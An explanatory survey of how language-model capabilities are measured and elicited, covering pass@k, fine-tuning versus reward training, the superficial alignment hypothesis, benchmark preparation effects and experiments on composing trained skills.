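# Measuring Latent Capabilities of Language Models: Fine-Tuning, Prompting and Untrained Behaviour

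## What a test score says about what a model can do

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers, safety researchers and regulators test these models to learn whether they can, for example, solve mathematics problems or help with a cyberattack. The results depend a good deal on how the testers ask. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but has not shown under the test conditions used so far. Elicitation means getting the model to show it, by prompting, training or other means.

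A model may fail a set of problems when testers simply ask, then succeed on fresh problems of the same kind after they train it on some examples. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or taught it a new one, which is called acquisition. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both cases can begin with identical scores and end in improvement, so the scores alone do not distinguish them. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with a little data and computing power, whereas teaching a new one takes more of both.

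### Training and prompting

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The base model is the model before the training being studied, often straight after pretraining.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only a statement of the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples before the question.

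Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the desired answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token. People may write these answers, a stronger model may supply them, or a checker may pick them out of the model's own attempts. Li and Liu (2026) stress in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that what the training can add depends on where the answers come from.

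Reward training, which most papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model writes eight answers to each problem and a program scores each one 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and nothing pushes the model towards the right answer. This training therefore needs some successes to start from. Reinforcement means making a behaviour more frequent when the model already produces it some of the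 time.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It freezes the model's large weight matrices, adds to each the product of two thin matrices, and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original.

### Rival readings of a gain

Wang and colleagues applied reward training to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, using a single problem copied to fill each batch. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same result. There are four possible explanations for such a gain, and more than one can be true.

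The model may have had the ability before training. Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because one example carries almost no new knowledge. Training on a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well and raised the model's score to 72.8%. The base model could already do most of the steps in that problem and failed mainly on the last one, computing the cube root of 2048. Li and Liu make this explanation more precise by defining a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it only makes behaviours in that set more reliable, and capability creation if it enlarges the set.

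Training can also supply the ability. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic checks. With one attempt per problem, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none. Codex, a model of the same size that they had fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens of code, solved 28.8%. Another result suggests that the skill came from the code. Models that started from a pretrained language model converged faster than models trained from scratch, but did no better. Training on code may not have supplied all of the ability, though, because the same researchers had noticed earlier that GPT-3 could write simple programs without any training aimed at code.

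A third possibility is that the model learned the form of the answer, or what the question was asking for. "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable answers, including "4" and "a simple addition problem", and Donoway and colleagues note that a single example may be enough to show which one the tester wants. Format learning also shows up when researchers measure training in bits. Wang and colleagues tested how much of their own result format could explain. They repeated the training on the sail problem but rewarded any response from which the checker could extract a final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy still reached 65.4%, a gain of 29 points, compared with 37 points under the full reward.

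However, "format" covers two different faults. A model may fail to reach an answer, or it may answer correctly in a form that the scoring program misses. Up to about 40% of the responses from Wang and colleagues' base model ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching a result. A second language model, which judged the responses regardless of where the answer appeared, gave the base model 35.8%, almost exactly the official score, so the scoring program was not overlooking correct answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found the second fault on a large scale. Asked a science question, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its reward-trained successor put a B inside the box notation that mathematicians use to mark a final answer. A program that reads only the box would count only the successor's answer.

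Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that reads a stated answer in either place. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0. In the pooled results, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain, or 77% when independent language models read the outputs. Lyu chose which scoring program to use for each test, so these figures do not correct any published score. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another recipe, format accounted for almost none of the gain.

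The last explanation is that the model memorized test problems during pretraining, since pretraining text comes largely from the web, where these problems circulate with their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in the same 500-problem test and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger sibling of the model in the one-example experiment, reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

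Wu and colleagues then found that even random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy on the old test. On freshly generated arithmetic, which the model could not have memorised, correct rewards raised accuracy but random ones did not do so reliably. Memory can therefore inflate gains on familiar problems, but it does not explain all improvement under reward training. The one-example result comes from the same model family and the same test, so some of it may be recall. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem, its score rose only from 40.8% to 46.4%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the Llama model had already been through instruction training and showed far less of the repetition that lowered the Qwen model's score.

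### Many attempts at one problem

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single failure is weak evidence. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Take one problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

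pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A test with one attempt per problem would nearly always record a failure, even though the model would solve the problem at least once in most sets of 256 attempts.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k for a whole test as the average of this quantity over the problems, each with its own p. Because it is an average, a score of 1% at one attempt could mean that every problem has p = 0.01, or that the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others. With 256 attempts, the score would rise to 92% in the first case and stay at 1% in the second.

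In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result, so Chen and colleagues introduced an estimator that most later work has adopted. The tester samples n attempts, at least as many as k, counts the c that are correct, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n are all wrong.

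The same arithmetic shows how a modest change inside a model can look like a new skill. Li and Liu describe the ideal outcome of reward training with a penalty for drift from the original model. The old probability of each answer is multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For the problem with p = 0.01, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β = 0.1, the probability of a correct answer is multiplied by e^10, about 22,000, before rescaling. The share of correct answers then rises from 1% to more than 99%. The single-attempt score goes from near zero to near perfect, although the model could already produce all of these answers before training. Researchers dispute whether real reward training works like this and whether a high pass@k shows an ability at all.

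### Three questions for a test

A tester may want to know what the model does in ordinary use, what a user could get from it with more effort, or what a copy could do after modest retraining. For the small Qwen model, the answers differ widely. It solves 36.0% of MATH500 when simply asked, 59.0% with the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt, and 72.8% after reward training on that problem. The retraining was modest in data but less so in computation, because Wang and colleagues sampled about 1.6 million attempts at the one problem on eight data-centre processors.

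What a user could get from a model also depends on whether the user can check its answers. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. Given 100 attempts per problem, a user who had the tests could find a working program for 77.5% of the problems. A user without the tests, who kept the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, would get a working program for 44.5%.

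These questions correspond to different ideas of what it means to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a conditional analysis in which, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to try. Testers still have to decide what counts as trying, and for safety work the choice often depends on who might misuse the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach with prompting, fine-tuning or extra computation. It also concedes that testers can always find another way to improve the score, so the definition gives no clear stopping point. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method describes only a test set-up.

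### Two kinds of error

A capability test can miss an ability the model has. The prompt may be poor, or the model may have too few attempts or lack the tools it needs. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the answer as reasons not to count one failed item as a missing capability. In a safety evaluation, missing an ability can lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards, and someone may later bring out the ability with a better technique.

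A test score can also suggest an ability that the model does not have. Zero-shot and few-shot tests assume that the model has not already trained on the task. If it has, the score gives a false impression of competence, according to *Task Contamination* (2023). Likewise, a test that includes training overstates what the model could do beforehand if the training itself teaches the skill.

A faulty scoring program can miss one model's correct answers and so give another model a false advantage. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to end with a line stating the letter of their answer, but its scoring program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong lost the mark. On one probe, this fault alone put the fine-tuned model 29.8 points ahead of a wordier model whose correct answers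 the program had missed.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about which of these errors is more serious, and therefore about what a score after training means. Many think fine-tuning reveals what the model learned in pretraining. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), for example, describes reward training as sharpening the base model's existing output. Others respond that training can create the ability it is meant to measure. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) raises a similar concern about models whose developers prepared them for a type of test without leaking its questions. A stricter view counts only behaviour that appears without training on the task. This is consistent with a rule from animal psychology, which *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) applies to AI, that a result means little unless one knows the subject's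 previous training. A fourth view replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of how much a model needs before it performs well, such as the amount of information it must absorb. In *Bits That Count*, a few bits from a single example were sometimes enough.

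## The view that fine-tuning reveals what pretraining put there

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a language model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment, which trains a model to respond as users want, teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is correct, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a useful assistant.

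### A thousand examples

Developers at the time were training assistants on instruction sets with millions of examples and on feedback from human annotators. Zhou and colleagues instead fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied widely but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant, so the examples were alike mainly in the form of their replies.

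Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The most informative comparison is with Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples. The crowd workers still tended to prefer the model trained on 1,000. That model could also hold a conversation without training on any dialogues, and it became much better at it after Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to its training data.

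These results show which answers people liked, but provide little evidence of whether the model could solve harder problems. The 1,000 examples also came to about 750,000 tokens, enough to teach the model a good deal. A stricter test would limit how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

### Training a few parameters chosen at random

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) limited fine-tuning to a small number of randomly chosen parameters. They compared the result with the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned copy. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned copy 80%, a restricted run that scored 50% would have recovered half the gap.

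Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across subject areas, task formats, model sizes and model families. It also held for reasoning models and when models had more computing power to work out their answers.

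The figures are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, since a better choice might need fewer. They do not describe what every random set will achieve. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, note that the experiment involved a search over training settings and random seeds.

### How much a few parameters can hold

Results like these support the hypothesis because so few parameters can hold very little information. Computers commonly store a trained parameter in 16 bits, so 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about two or three lines of plain text. It seems impossible to explain from scratch how to solve school mathematics problems in so little space. If the fine-tuned model can solve them, the rest of what it needs must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning can only have unlocked it. More generally, if a skill takes s bits to specify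 from scratch and fine-tuning can add at most c bits to the model, the original model supplied at least s − c bits.

For this to work, c has to include all the information that training could have stored. A parameter with unlimited precision could hold any amount of information, so c depends on the number of bits in each parameter as well as the number of parameters. The choice of which parameters to train can also store information. Selecting 10,000 positions out of 20 million can encode up to about 124,000 bits, compared with 160,000 bits in the parameters themselves. Selecting the positions at random removes almost all of this extra capacity. Searching over random seeds restores only a little, since keeping the best of 1,024 runs adds at most 10 bits.

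The other quantity, s, is harder to measure. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that measuring it would mean finding the shortest program that does the task without any pretrained model. They have indirect evidence that s is large. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 7-billion-parameter network with random starting weights reached only 1.1%, even with their largest changes. The same network reached 67.6% starting from its pretrained weights, so the fine-tuning data alone were not enough to teach the skill.

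Even when both quantities are known, the size argument shows where most of the information came from, but not that the model had the ability before training. A computer program with one wrong character may fail on every input, even though almost all of it is correct and the fix takes only a few bits. In the same way, 200 bytes of training might supply a missing link between two things a model could already do. To show that the model already had the ability, one would want evidence that it sometimes succeeded before training.

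The argument also weakens as the update grows. Ten thousand 16-bit parameters hold 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words of text, which might be enough for a set of useful methods. The first half of the gain needs far fewer parameters, but much of it could come from learning the answer format. In Wang and colleagues' one-example experiment, rewarding format alone produced most of the gain.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the update smaller still, training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. These numbers set the strength of fixed patterns of change across the model's weight matrices, so a tiny update could shift the whole network. Training them with rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K and from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500. Training all 7.6 billion parameters reached 78.2% on MATH500.

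Twenty-six bytes seem too few to hold much mathematics, but the size of the GSM8K gain depends on the starting score. In a second comparison in the same paper, which uses another group's baseline, the model scores 88.2% before the 13 parameters are trained and 91.8% after, a gain of 3.6 points. The model had also been through instruction training already, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems.

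The training method also matters. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters brought the model to only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked answer contains many details irrelevant to solving the problem, and that nothing in the data marks which details matter. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so the model has less to store.

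Sehanobish and Lovering found a different pattern when they varied which LoRA parameters they trained. In most of their supervised fine-tuning tests, random sets did about as well as chosen ones. In reward training on base models, the choice mattered much more. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, training 10,000 random parameters moved the GSM8K score from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training 10,000 chosen ones raised it to 64.2%, slightly above ordinary LoRA. They traced the difference to how the updates add up. Successive updates in supervised fine-tuning point in similar directions, so almost any set of parameters picks up the signal, whereas in reward training they mostly cancel out except in a small number of parameters.

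Failing to elicit an ability by training a few random parameters is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. The number of parameters needed also varies with the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, training 5,000 random parameters closed only about half of the gap between the starting model and ordinary LoRA, even with supervised fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

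Researchers can also test the hypothesis by looking inside the network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they had built in themselves, compiling some models directly from a program and training others on strings generated by an artificial grammar. They counted a model as having an ability if a linear readout from one of its layers gave the right answer for every input in a stated range. By this definition, a model can have an ability that its output does not show.

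In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count certain letters in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some runs they planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data: each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. When pretraining had included very little counting of b's, the fine-tuned model came to depend on the shortcut and did badly on strings without it.

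The original skill was still intact in these models. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could still detect the number of a's. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small addition that fine-tuning had made around the old ability.

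They then trained the models on the original task again, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. Fast recovery could just mean that the task is easy to learn, so they compared these models with one that had learned in pretraining to count b's and now had to learn to count a's. Fine-tuned models whose pretraining had included plenty of b-counting regained the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had come to rely on the shortcut took about 3,000. The comparison model needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, meaning larger changes at each step.

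Jain and colleagues repeated the test on more realistic models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists and then trained them to include twists again. Some still wrote many twists after the first round, which makes their recovery look faster than it was. Two began the second round with twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twist stories in pretraining. After 300 steps they had reached 69% and 81%, while the control had reached 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

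This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. A safety team that trains a model to stop doing something should not assume that the model can no longer do it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a related result for models pretrained on two different schedules. After fine-tuning, models in both groups almost never produced unwanted text, but prompts built to trigger a particular learned rule brought that text out more often in one group than in the other.

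This is not enough to establish the hypothesis, however, because old abilities can survive fine-tuning even when the model has just learned the new behaviour. Jain and colleagues describe such a case in their own experiment, where some models were poor at counting b's before fine-tuning and learned to do it during fine-tuning. Their conclusions also concern fine-tuning with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, which is common practice, but the higher of the two rates they tried sometimes disturbed the old computation more deeply.

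### Scores that keep rising

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores kept rising after the first handful of fine-tuning examples. If pretraining supplies the ability, one might instead expect a few examples to bring out most of it and further examples to add little. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor, though this trend must eventually end because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

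They also tested the LIMA training set. Llama-3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on its 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 examples from GSM8K itself. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the same problems in 84.4% of comparisons between the two models. A preference test, the kind of evidence Zhou and colleagues relied on, can therefore favour a model that gets most of the problems wrong.

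To find out what the extra data changed, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Improvement in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They conclude that models do not learn all of their abilities in pretraining. The drop in reasoning errors rules out the idea that fine-tuning only teaches format. But it does not show that the models learned a new skill, because a model also makes fewer errors when it becomes more reliable at reasoning it could already do.

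Training without correct answers comes closer to separating new skill from greater reliability. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a base model labels examples itself over several rounds, with the requirement that its labels be logically consistent, and then trains on them. With about 2,000 examples, this recovered 91–99% of the gain from training on true labels. The model was not given the correct answers, so most of that gain must have come from what it already knew. With about 30,000 examples, training on true labels worked better. The extra gain may be new learning, although accurate labels could also be better at eliciting what the model already knows.

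Pretraining seems to affect how far later training can take a model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that better base models stayed ahead after fine-tuning and that larger ones gained more from extra data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the computing power used in pretraining predicts the best scores after further training more reliably than it predicts the base model's scores. Base models were already close to those best scores on tests of knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction following. The hypothesis would explain these results, but so would the idea that pretraining makes a model a faster learner.

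Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to the objection by making the hypothesis more precise. They say that Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take it to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its highest possible score. They argue that the claim has to name a target score, and they restate it in terms of task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the base model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of their base models had started above 30%. A small change can account for a large part of the score even if the last few points take much more data.

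This answers the objection but weakens the claim. For another base model, SmolLM3, the GSM8K score kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. A shorter program may exist, but a change that large has ample room for a new skill, so the size argument doesn't apply to it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found no principled way to decide how short a program, or how high a score, would make an adaptation superficial.

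## The view that training can create the ability it is meant to measure

A tester who fine-tunes a model before testing it may measure what the fine-tuning taught, if the update is large enough to hold a new skill. Comparisons of existing models show that practice at a type of task explains much of the difference between their scores. In some experiments with invented tasks, where researchers control what the model has learned about the task, models solve problems after training that they almost never solved before.

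### Practice at the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test to choose training data, without including the test's own questions. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 mixed instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI reworded some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on trial versions' benchmark scores. None of this is malpractice, but it means a base model may already have been trained extensively on the kind of task a test uses before anyone tests it.

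To estimate the effect, they tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For each test they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to pretrain it, r is the accuracy of pure guessing and ε is noise. Below the threshold c the model only guesses, and above it accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones pretrained with the same computing power. This cutoff was chosen because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Moving it by a few months did not change the findings.

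Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested the models again. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained the most, and some rose from chance to well above it. Newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar data.

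The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead using only older models. They trained a copy of each older model on the practice data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Training both the copies and the originals further on the same data cut the lead to 0.6 points.

On MMLU, the practice seems mainly to have taught models how to answer multiple-choice questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use a cloze format, in which the prompt contains no list of options and the scoring program selects the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on either test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze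 cut their lead from about 7 points to 0.8. The older models apparently had as much knowledge as the newer ones but lacked a way of showing it, so this part of the evidence fits the elicitation view rather well.

The mathematics result is harder to explain in that way. The practice data for GSM8K came to about 200 million tokens, more than 250 times the size of the LIMA training set, so it cannot be dismissed as too small to have taught the model the ability.

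### More training as the remedy

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not think anyone can detect or forbid this kind of preparation, so they recommend giving it to every model. They compare it to altitude training. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up.

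Giving every model the same extra training before the test makes comparisons fairer. Before this training, every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly superior. Afterwards, the scores of Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed much the same line when plotted against computing power. The apparent advantage of newer models at a given level of computing power shrank about sixfold. Across all 56 models, the fitted equation accounted for 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K, up from 94% and 90%.

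But a fair comparison of models after training does not show what each could do beforehand. Suppose two models both score 60% on GSM8K after training on the 600,000 problems. One may have needed only to learn what kind of answer the test required, while the other may have learned most of its arithmetic from the training data. The adjusted score therefore measures how well a model of a given size and pretraining can perform after a set amount of further training. This is useful for choosing a model to fine-tune, but much less so for finding out what a model could already do.

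Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that preparing every model equally for a task takes a good deal of fine-tuning, which not every evaluator can afford, and that suitable data for many tasks are expensive or do not exist. An outsider would also struggle to correct for any training a developer has done on private data.

### Abilities that appear in weaker models after fine-tuning

Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Smaller models score no better than chance, and accuracy starts to climb beyond a certain scale. Fine-tuning lowers that scale. Among the older models in the same study, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10^22 operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10^20 operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

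Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this shift to forecast what future models would do. They took copies of OpenLLaMA models saved at many stages of pretraining, and measured the strength of each by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. They described accuracy on a task as

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

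Accuracy stays at the floor B until the loss drops below E, the point of emergence, and then rises. Fine-tuning on more examples raised E, so weaker models also scored above B. E fitted the formula E = k · (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples. Snell and colleagues estimated the constants using only models too weak to succeed when prompted without fine-tuning. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a few-shot prompt, to predict how strong a model would have to be to succeed without fine-tuning.

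They checked the method on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, where stronger models had already passed the point of emergence. Their best predictions of the loss at which emergence occurred were within 0.1 nats. In some cases the prediction held for models pretrained with up to four times as much computing power as any used to make it. That is a small increase, since developers may increase computing power by much more between generations. The outcomes on all four tests were also already known.

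When fine-tuning is used this way, a weak model's success is evidence about a stronger model that nobody has trained yet, whether or not the weak model already had the ability. The curves do not rule out that it did, because a faint ability that needs many examples to bring out would also show up in weaker models as the data grew.

### Building new skills from trained parts

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in an existing model's pretraining data, so it is hard to prove with public tests that the model lacked a skill. Several groups have therefore invented tasks that could not have been in any pretraining data. They teach a model the separate parts of a task, then test whether it can combine them.

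Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions with meaningless names such as func_16, each of which reorders, filters or otherwise changes a string of characters. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of each function and collected its correct worked answers. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorise what each name meant. In the second stage, the model was given only the names and had to evaluate nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)). A program rewarded it when the final string was correct. The test used combinations of a separate group of functions, which had appeared in training only individually.

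Reward training on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on three or more. Reward training on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to around 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on correct solutions to the same two-function problems, but it reached only 15% on new pairs and never passed 2.6% on three functions. What the reward-trained model learned about nesting string functions carried over to an arithmetic puzzle, provided it had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

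This is probably the clearest demonstration that training can add something the parts alone do not supply. But the model must already have been able to solve some two-function problems when the second stage began, because reward training needs some correct attempts to work with. Llama had also almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code. Training greatly improved its ability to apply nesting to functions it had memorised, and to keep going for more steps than it had practised.

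*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used facts about invented people to study two skills and a task that combines them. One skill was recalling facts memorised in training, and the other was using new facts supplied in the prompt. A combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember who the editor's partner is and what that partner does. Some test questions followed a chain of relations seen in training, some joined familiar relations in a new order, and some included a relation, such as "advisor", that appeared in no training question.

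The results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B depended heavily on what came first:

| Training | Familiar chains | New order | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills only | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Supervised, combined task only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Supervised on separate skills, then reward training on the combined task | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Supervised on everything together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

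Cheng and colleagues found that supervised training on the combined task alone produced a model that was good at familiar chains but poor at new relations. Teaching the separate skills first, then rewarding correct answers on 12,800 combined questions, more than doubled the score on new relations. The same reward training helped far less when only one of the two skills had been taught beforehand. They also gave models a small amount of supervised practice on the combined task, enough to match the starting score of the model that had learned both skills separately. These models gained very little from reward training, so the starting score was a poor guide to how much a model could still learn.

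Cheng and colleagues conclude that reward training creates a new strategy when the model already has the component skills. The reward-trained model kept its advantage with up to 512 attempts per question, so it was not just finding the same answers sooner. Two rows of the table complicate this conclusion. The model that had only the component skills already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions, so it could sometimes combine those skills. Supervised training on everything together also did nearly as well on new relations, so reward training was not the only way to reach about that level of performance.

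The Countdown puzzle shows in more detail what a model lacks when it fails. The player combines a few numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, grouped solutions by pattern, so 9/3 + 1 counts as an instance of A/B + C. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

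In another run, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The trained model learned to use these patterns anyway, first the short one and then the longer ones built on it. The base model could already write expressions of all these types, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even when sampled heavily. Training therefore mainly improved the model's ability to recognise when to use them.

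Some combinations remained difficult. The smallest model got four-number expressions right 88% of the time when they divided one pair by another, but only 61% of the time when they divided a single number by a group of three. In the second case, the model has to write the division before it has worked out the harder part that follows. A reward-trained model can seem to have learned composition in general when it has learned some shapes of expression much better than others.

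### How better steps can look like a new ability

Models can improve greatly on complex problems without learning how to combine steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for single steps, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. The tasks came from four artificial systems of algebra, including one based on knitting instructions and another on a simplified Enigma machine.

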